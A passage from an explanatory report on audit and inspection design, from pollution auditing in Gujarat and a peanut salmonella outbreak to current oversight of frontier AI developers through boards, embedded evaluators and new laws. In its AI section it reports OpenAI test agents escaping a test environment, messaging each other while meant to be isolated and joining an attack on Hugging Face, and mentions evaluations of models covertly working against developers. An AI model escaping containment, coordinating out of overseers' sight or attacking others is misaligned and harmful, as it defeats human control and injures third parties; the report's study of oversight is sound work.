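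The nursing-home studies still suggest a way to avoid the effect that Gonzalez and colleagues found in Java, where villagers raised fewer problems when they expected an audit. In Connecticut, the volunteers have a definite part in the inspection, so they have less reason to leave everything to the professionals. However, the inspections are meant to be a surprise, and each volunteer who knows the date makes a leak more likely.

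## What does each design contribute to an audit?

In Connecticut's nursing homes, volunteers and inspectors do different parts of the same job, and an audit can be shared in a similar way. Someone has to choose and pay the auditor, set the scope, gather evidence, test it, reach a conclusion, publish the report and follow it up. The audited company often controls several of these stages and can weaken the audit at any of them. The table shows what an oversight board and an inspectorate can do about this. It assumes the inspectorate can impose penalties, which the UK bodies described earlier cannot do.

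| Stage | How a company can weaken it | What a board can do | What an inspectorate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and paying the auditor | Hire the cheapest or most lenient | Appoint the auditor and pay from a common fund | Bar auditors who file false reports |
| Setting the scope | Leave out the riskiest work | Add whatever worries staff or neighbours | Add hazards seen at other companies |
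| Gathering evidence | Tidy up and withhold records | Receive staff concerns and pass them on | Compel the company to hand over records |
| Testing the evidence | Supply figures that nobody checks | Ask how the auditor checked them | Repeat measurements and compare companies |
| Reaching a conclusion | Press the auditor to soften it | Question the auditor without managers present | Compare it with what inspectors found |
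| Publishing | Keep the report private | Publish it, or press for publication | Require the company to report serious failures |
| Following up | Promise changes and delay them | Keep asking in public | Return, and penalise the company |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and peanut paste to other food companies. In January 2009 officials traced an outbreak of Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, to its plant in Blakely, Georgia. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reports that 691 people fell ill and nine died.

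Kellogg, one of the plant's customers, required an audit, but Peanut Corporation paid for it. The auditor, AIB International, rated the plant "superior" in 2007 and 2008 (Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*). At a congressional hearing, Representative Bart Stupak read out an email in which the auditor told the plant, "So we need to get your plant set up for any audit" (Food Engineering's *FDA recalls continue on salmonella*). AIB's chief executive replied that the email concerned an audit due in March 2009, not the ones that had produced the ratings, and that another auditor had also praised the plant in 2008 (Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information*, 2009).

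Nestlé, a potential customer, sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Stupak concluded that auditors judged Peanut Corporation differently when it was not paying them. That is plausible, but Nestlé's auditors came in different years and may have applied a stricter standard. Skill also mattered, because AIB's auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry Salmonella. He might have missed the danger regardless of who paid him.

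### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. The study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, as did the experiment with extra inspections. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

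Auditors' prices suggested that many were not doing proper audits, despite rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800 to carry out, but plants paid about $480 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as $200.

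The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
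- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants with ordinary audits, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two systems. Its first two rows show how many readings of particulates, the fine particles in smoke, fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

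| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform reduced false reports by about 80 per cent. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, although 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Some of this gap could have arisen without false reporting, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. But the auditors' readings bunched tightly just below the limit, which honest readings probably would not do.

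Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with reformed audits. The reform must therefore have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

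The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's lenience towards ordinary polluters helps to explain this, and it also weakened the effect of the extra inspections. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

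### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Auditors' reported pollution readings at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not introduce it at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants if they had recently faced a back-check there.

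The parts probably work better together. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain clients by being lenient, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get much less than a proportionate share of the benefit.

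Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They followed it for only two years and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

In the experiment, researchers assigned the auditors and colleges did the back-checks, so it supports giving these jobs to someone independent but doesn't show whether a board or an inspectorate would do them better. An oversight board is a natural choice for assigning and paying auditors, since this mainly requires independence from the companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which a pooled fund would select and pay the assessors.

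A board that assigns auditors at random should draw only from those who know the hazard. Otherwise, it could easily send a fresh-produce expert to a peanut plant. The board may also need to keep the same auditor at a complicated company for several years, as with resident inspectors.

### Setting the scope

AIB's standard audit of the Blakely plant cost about $1,000. AIB also sold a more thorough audit for $20,000 to $30,000. Powell and colleagues point out that companies that receive several quotes often pick the cheapest, which probably buys the least of the auditor's time.

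Two other outbreaks show that a good rating can mean little when the audit's scope is narrow. In 2007 officials linked a snack called Veggie Booty to Salmonella. AIB had given an "excellent" rating to the plant that made the snack, but the audit had not covered the ingredient suppliers. In 2011 cantaloupes caused an outbreak of Listeria, a different bacterium. Earlier research had concentrated on Salmonella, and Powell and colleagues suggest that the industry's standards may not have dealt adequately with Listeria.

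A lay board could have helped in the snack case, because it takes no training to ask where the ingredients come from and whether anyone has checked the suppliers. It would probably not have noticed that the melon standard didn't cover a bacterium. An expert board might have noticed, and an inspectorate could have learned of the danger from cases at other companies. If the audit's scope depends on both kinds of question, the board can consult the inspectorate before approving it.

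### Gathering evidence

The most important evidence at Blakely was in the company's own files. Its tests had detected Salmonella 12 times since 2007, according to Pink Sheet (2009). Sometimes an outside laboratory then reported a negative result, and the company released the ingredients. But a negative second test proves little, because Salmonella can sit in small pockets of peanut butter that the next sample misses.

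Auditors like AIB's have no legal power to demand records, but official inspectors did not find the test results either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had last inspected the plant itself in 2001, according to Harkin (2009), in *Letter to Dr. Stephen Sundlof*, and had since paid the state of Georgia to do it. State inspectors recorded no violations in December 2007. They returned on 10 June 2008 for three and a half hours. Their report, which the FDA has published, lists a badly stored scraper, a steel-wool pad that might shed metal, and dust on a fan. They took no samples. Their checklist had a line for shellfish records, which they marked as satisfactory, but none for laboratory tests of the product.

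The FDA's own inspectors examined the plant from 9 to 27 January 2009, after the outbreak drew attention to it. They reviewed the company's test records and found it had shipped products that had tested positive. Sundlof (2009), who ran the FDA's food-safety centre, told Congress that nobody had disclosed these records to federal or state inspectors during earlier routine inspections. He asked for a law giving inspectors better access to records during such inspections. DeWaal told the Senate agriculture committee that Georgia's inspectors had lacked full access to the plant's safety records.

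It is less clear whether the state inspectors had ever asked for the test results. The FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2009) on an inspection in August and September 2007 records no refusals by the company. A legal right to records would have made it harder for the company to refuse, but inspectors who rely on a general checklist may not think to use that right. The inspectors who came in January also knew what to look for because people were already ill.

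A board might have obtained evidence from employees. Supermarket News' *More changes needed food safety audits* reports that an employee told a newspaper the plant was thoroughly sanitised only before AIB's annual visits. If an employee had told a board this earlier, the board could have instructed the auditor to come without notice. It is unknown whether anyone at Blakely would have trusted a board enough to tell it.

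### Testing the evidence

Suppose that auditors submit 100 reports, all of which pass the companies concerned, and that 15 of the passes are false. An inspectorate picks ten reports at random and back-checks them. The chance that all ten are sound is

85/100 × 84/99 × … × 76/91 ≈ 0.18,

so the inspectorate has about an 82 per cent chance of testing at least one false pass. With fewer repeats, the chance falls quickly.

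| Reports repeated | Chance of testing at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

These figures hold only if the companies and their auditors cannot predict which reports the inspectorate will repeat. If they know all ten in advance, they can make sure that those ten are accurate, and the chance of detection falls to zero. This is worse than having no back-checks, because ten clean repeats would make the other 90 reports look reliable. If they learn of only five of the ten, the inspectorate still has a 56 per cent chance of detection from the other five.

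An inspectorate may also test a false pass without recognising it. If it misses half of the false passes it tests, its chance of exposing at least one falls from 82 to about 55 per cent. Conditions may have changed since the audit, so one mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. In Gujarat, the back-checkers used the same methods as the auditors and visited soon after them, and the bonus depended on an auditor's average accuracy.

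Back-checks are better at exposing dishonest auditors than at finding dangerous companies. On average, ten back-checks would test only 1.5 of the 15 false passes. But proof that an auditor invented one reading is a good reason to re-examine everything else that auditor has signed. An auditor who expects this has less reason to invent readings.

An inspectorate can find signs of false reporting without visiting any sites by comparing reports from many companies. A board that oversees one plant might be reassured by a pollution reading just below the limit. A regulator that sees 73 per cent of plants report readings in the same narrow band should suspect that auditors are making them up. Boards can use this method too if they pool their reports and have someone to analyse them.

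### Reaching a conclusion, publishing it and following it up

The 2008 audit report on Blakely did mention that open containers of product needed improvement, and it recommended cleaning and sealing gaps in the plant's support beams. But a customer who read only the "superior" rating would not have known about these faults. A board could ask the auditor why they did not lower the rating, and publish the answer.

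Inspectors' grades may be no more informative than auditors'. Powell and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, in which restaurants linked to outbreaks had scored no differently from the others. An inspectorate that wants to judge auditors' conclusions should also test whether its own scores predict harm.

Even a frank audit conclusion may go unread. Powell and colleagues note that neither the food auditor nor the audited company has to tell a regulator about a failure, and that customers often do not study the report. A board with the right to publish would partly solve this. The board might first give a company a fixed time to correct minor faults, as the US accounting inspectorate does with weaknesses in quality control, but a delay is hard to defend when people are already in danger.

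In Gujarat the reports did reach the regulator, but it barely used them. Industry asked the courts to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow them up, while the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. The regulator had little reason to act on reports it did not believe, which in turn gave auditors little reason to make them accurate. The reform helped to break this cycle by making the reports more accurate, but it relied on a regulator already willing to punish the worst polluters.

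### Internal audit

A company can also audit itself. Internal audit checks how well an organisation governs itself, manages risk and applies its controls. It became a discipline in the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Internal auditors may be employees, contractors or a mixture.

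Internal auditors report directly to the company's board of directors. The head of internal audit proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the directors approve it. Reporting to the board is meant to stop managers from suppressing findings about their own departments. This works only if the directors also control the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit. If the chief executive decides these things, the head of internal audit may put the chief executive's wishes ahead of the board's.

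The main advantage of internal auditors is that they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, whereas an outside auditor may see only what the company provides. They also know the organisation and can return whenever they like. But their findings go to the directors, who may prefer to keep them private. Peanut Corporation's tests, a similar internal check, repeatedly detected the contamination, but the results did not reach the state inspectors. Reporting to the board might not have helped there, because the president also owned the company.

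Outside overseers can make internal audit more useful without taking it over. An oversight board could meet the head of internal audit without managers present and ask which planned audits the company had postponed or narrowed. An inspectorate could obtain the internal auditors' working papers and repeat some of their tests. It should still do its own checks. The examiners at Wells Fargo relied on an internal audit instead when they reviewed staff pay.

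Managers might become more guarded with internal auditors if the auditors' notes could reach an inspectorate, just as the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model is more guarded with a strict board. One compromise is to give outsiders automatic access to final reports and serious findings, but to working papers only when they are testing a particular audit.

### A division of labour

Given these strengths, the board could govern the audit and the inspectorate could test it, without either having to do the whole audit. The board would assign the auditor, pay from a fund that the companies finance, approve the scope, receive concerns from staff, publish the report and keep a public list of unfinished work. The inspectorate would compel records, choose which parts of the audit to repeat, compare results across companies and impose penalties.

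Separating the two roles also means that nobody has to judge their own choice of auditor. A board that appointed a weak auditor might be slow to admit it. An inspectorate that does the back-checks has no such reason to hesitate, provided it did not help choose the auditor.

The arrangement needs adjusting where there are few companies. With only one company and one audit a year, repeating one audit in ten would mean checking the auditor once a decade on average. The inspectorate would do better to repeat a random part of every audit, such as a tenth of the measurements or interviews, and to keep its selection secret until the auditor has submitted the results.

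Splitting responsibility may also lead each body to rely on the other, as villagers in Java may have relied on the auditors. Suppose that a board and an inspectorate would each find half of all concealed problems if they worked alone, and that their successes are independent. Together they would find 75 per cent. If each made less effort because the other was there, and found only 30 per cent, together they would find 51 per cent, barely more than either would have found alone. If each found only 25 per cent, together they would find 44 per cent, less than either would have found alone.

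Something like this may have happened with the peanuts. *Congress Grills Food Manufacturers on Safety* (2009) reports that Kellogg's chief executive told Congress his company had relied on AIB's report. The FDA relied on Georgia's inspectors. According to Perishable Pundit, a trade commentary site, Kellogg later looked into whether AIB's auditor had read the state's inspection reports. If he had, they would probably have reassured him, because the most recent one recorded no violations. The peanut company had kept its Salmonella results from the inspectors, and the auditor had found no fault serious enough to affect his rating, so a customer who saw both reports might have thought that each confirmed the other.

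The risk is smaller if each body has to do specific work itself, without relying on the other's conclusions. Inspectors could take their own measurements before reading the auditor's, to avoid being influenced by them. With each audit, the board could publish a list of what the auditor examined, what the inspectorate repeated and what both accepted on the company's word. At Blakely, such a list might have prompted someone to ask for the test results.

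## Who oversees frontier AI developers now?

No US inspectorate oversees frontier AI developers the way the NRC oversees nuclear plants. As of December 2026, most oversight comes from the companies' own boards and from outside evaluators the companies choose to let in. Several governments also have legal powers over the developers, but most of these are new.

### The companies' own boards

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a commercial company controlled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages safety and security when it develops and releases models. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated several concessions. One lets the committee require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. Another requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission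 of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

The committee therefore has more formal power than the DNFSB or the five UK inspectorates, which cannot stop anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. The public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

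Its independence and capacity are more doubtful. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other members oversaw a company they also helped govern. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director within a year of the restructuring but had not yet named one.

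The committee's biggest known challenge came in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May, and on 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

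OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. The delays Kolter described all concerned models, apparently before release, whereas the agents escaped during internal testing. A committee without its own staff would learn of such a problem only if managers reported it. The ethics boards that GAO tested relied on what others reported in much the same way.

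Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect some of its directors. In 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. The trustees can shape the whole company by choosing directors, but that power alone does not let them find out what managers are hiding. In this respect they are closer to the ministers who appoint Britain's chief inspectors than to the inspectors.

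Other developers have committed to less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, to score the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 would have scored 75 per cent, so the low scores are not simply due to impossible criteria.

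Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". However, they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company could have internal auditors without mentioning them in its safety framework.

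### The promise of employee-like access

For several years, outsiders have mostly tested models rather than the companies that make them. OpenAI has let independent teams examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, in what it describes as open-ended testing using the teams' own methods. But the teams may get little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio received four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that SecureBio has adopted.

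On 12 September 2026, weeks after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his. Such access would let outsiders examine training, internal use and safety decisions as well as finished models.

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter about what such a promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

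- Evaluators should be independent. AI developers should not own them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as security and customers' data.
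- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, several academics and people who work for evaluators. Evaluators would benefit from better terms, but the conditions address the same weaknesses that other overseers have had. Custody visitors in England, for instance, had no private conversations and were not free to publish.

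### Anthropic's first embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced the first partnership in mid-September. Staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR reports that they will have employee-like access, which would meet the letter's fifth condition.

Accenture's independence is less clear. It promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms under a separate business relationship, which seems hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other significant business. Anthropic also pays for the work directly. In its announcement, quoted by CNBC (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Until then, the evaluator depends for its fee on the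 company it evaluates, as food auditors and Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

Anthropic has been less specific than OpenAI's evaluators about publication and interviews. It said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It was also discussing pilots with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and with other nonprofits, which planned to use their own funds.

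### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The table summarises what each organisation will examine, based on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
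| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, leading to two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access, which is narrower than it had proposed |
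| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Sees models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Using several evaluators with different skills meets one of the letter's conditions. Goodfire's role looks less like oversight than the others' because its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Few inspectorates have had to consider an offer from the company they inspect, though the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

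Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its researchers will use OpenAI's equipment and see code, training data, test results and versions of models saved partway through training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it would make the company look bad.

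OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects what readers can judge. This is better than the arrangement for Britain's border inspector, whose published reports depended on what the Home Secretary removed and when. However, readers of a heavily redacted report would still have to take Apollo's word for its conclusions.

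The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Formal conversations must be recorded. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees therefore cannot report to Apollo in confidence something that managers would rather hide.

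Even when a conversation with an employee is authorised, Apollo can publish what the employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. A similar rule led inspectors to leave detainees' allegations out of their report on Brook House, though here the company itself may provide the confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which the inspectors did not do.

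### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Many researchers thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can help outsiders find their blind spots, she said, and messages would show what staff were telling one another. According to Infobae, Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

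OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were testing.

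OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to set limits. Evaluators often work with several competing developers, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about their staff taking proprietary information to rivals. But a company can control what information evaluators take away, for example by having them use its equipment and sign a confidentiality agreement. Restricting whom they may talk to does less to protect secrets, since they can already read the source code, and it makes an honest tip much less likely.

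Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because they were voluntary, and he thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise, though he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

The disagreement soon became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as covering one part of one model's training. The technology news site TechCrunch reported his complaint on 4 December, according to N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela*. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis.

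Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae, which also relays TechCrunch's report, Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that someone had tried to influence decisions while talks were under way. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

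Some of this may be a dispute about timing. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and the materials that OpenAI listed in November were for the first. The narrower access matters more if it turns out to be final, because Apollo has four claims to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Models do not do so even in demanding tests.
3. They have not tried to do so during internal use.
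4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Evidence from one stage of one model's training bears mainly on the first claim and would reveal little about what other models had done inside the company. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be honest, and the terms allow Apollo to list the questions it could not assess. But OpenAI could then truthfully say that an independent evaluator had examined its systems and published a report, and few people would read far enough to learn how little Apollo had been able to check.

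### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

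In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They denied leaking information about new model designs to the press. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. They said that board members and senior executives knew Balesni was working with people at other organisations on keeping models' reasoning readable, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked for this access to be removed but the IT department had failed to act, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

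OpenAI disputed that it was discouraging contact with evaluators and said it was finalising contracts with them. It announced the four agreements about a month later. No independent body has published findings on the dismissals, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

If staff believe that a colleague lost a job for talking to outsiders, they will probably say less, whether or not the belief is correct. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could then enforce them without seeming to punish candour.

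### What outside reviewers have found so far

The best-known outside review began after the attack on Hugging Face, when two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they spent six days on site, two at first and the rest over two return visits. That is at most 18 person-days, whereas Apollo's six researchers will have about 500 over four months. METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

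The review helped the public understand an unusually large incident. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three reviewers could not read all of that in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these analyses often left out key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

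The reviewers disclosed these serious limits, so readers can decide how far to trust the conclusions. The review is still weak evidence that outside evaluators can find concealed problems at an AI developer, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and the reviewers knew what to look for. The FDA's inspectors also knew what to look for at Blakely once people had fallen ill.

According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in a separate exercise between July and August. They found problems that the company says it has fixed, but the public saw only a broad summary.

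METR has also tried to compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one covering all of them, and plans to repeat this periodically. This is closer to an inspectorate's work than testing a single model before its release is. But companies took part voluntarily, and METR could publish their non-public information only with their approval.

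METR is open about its ties to the industry. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but it needs access to unreleased models and receives free use of the companies' products, both of which give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Under these conditions, the overseers at Brook House and Davis-Besse came to see things as the organisations they oversaw did, though none of this proves that METR has softened a finding.

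Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. NPR puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, and METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those they assess. METR at least has become less dependent on any one funder. It said in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

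Government evaluators have struggled with access too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the institute could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that they worked. The institute had the expertise to check this claim but no legal right to delay the release until it had done so.

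### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
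2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company responds.

The design resembles ordinary corporate auditing, and it lets evaluators reach the board without going through managers. But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an evaluator or what makes one independent. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that these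 definitions are missing. Under the accord as written, a company could satisfy the third layer with a narrow review by a firm that had helped to design its controls.

The fourth layer has a similar gap, because OpenAI could present its Safety and Security Committee as the independent committee the accord asks for, even though nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also govern the company.

### Powers in law

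A California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. That is a small sum for a company that reportedly considered paying $5 billion for one of its evaluators. The law also lets companies decide much of what their frameworks say. Not For Private Gain compared the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 with its older, voluntary one. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, whereas the newer one, which the state can enforce, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

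In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both bills. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom developed the idea of independent verification organisations, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A registry makes auditors easier to identify, but it cannot by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient one.

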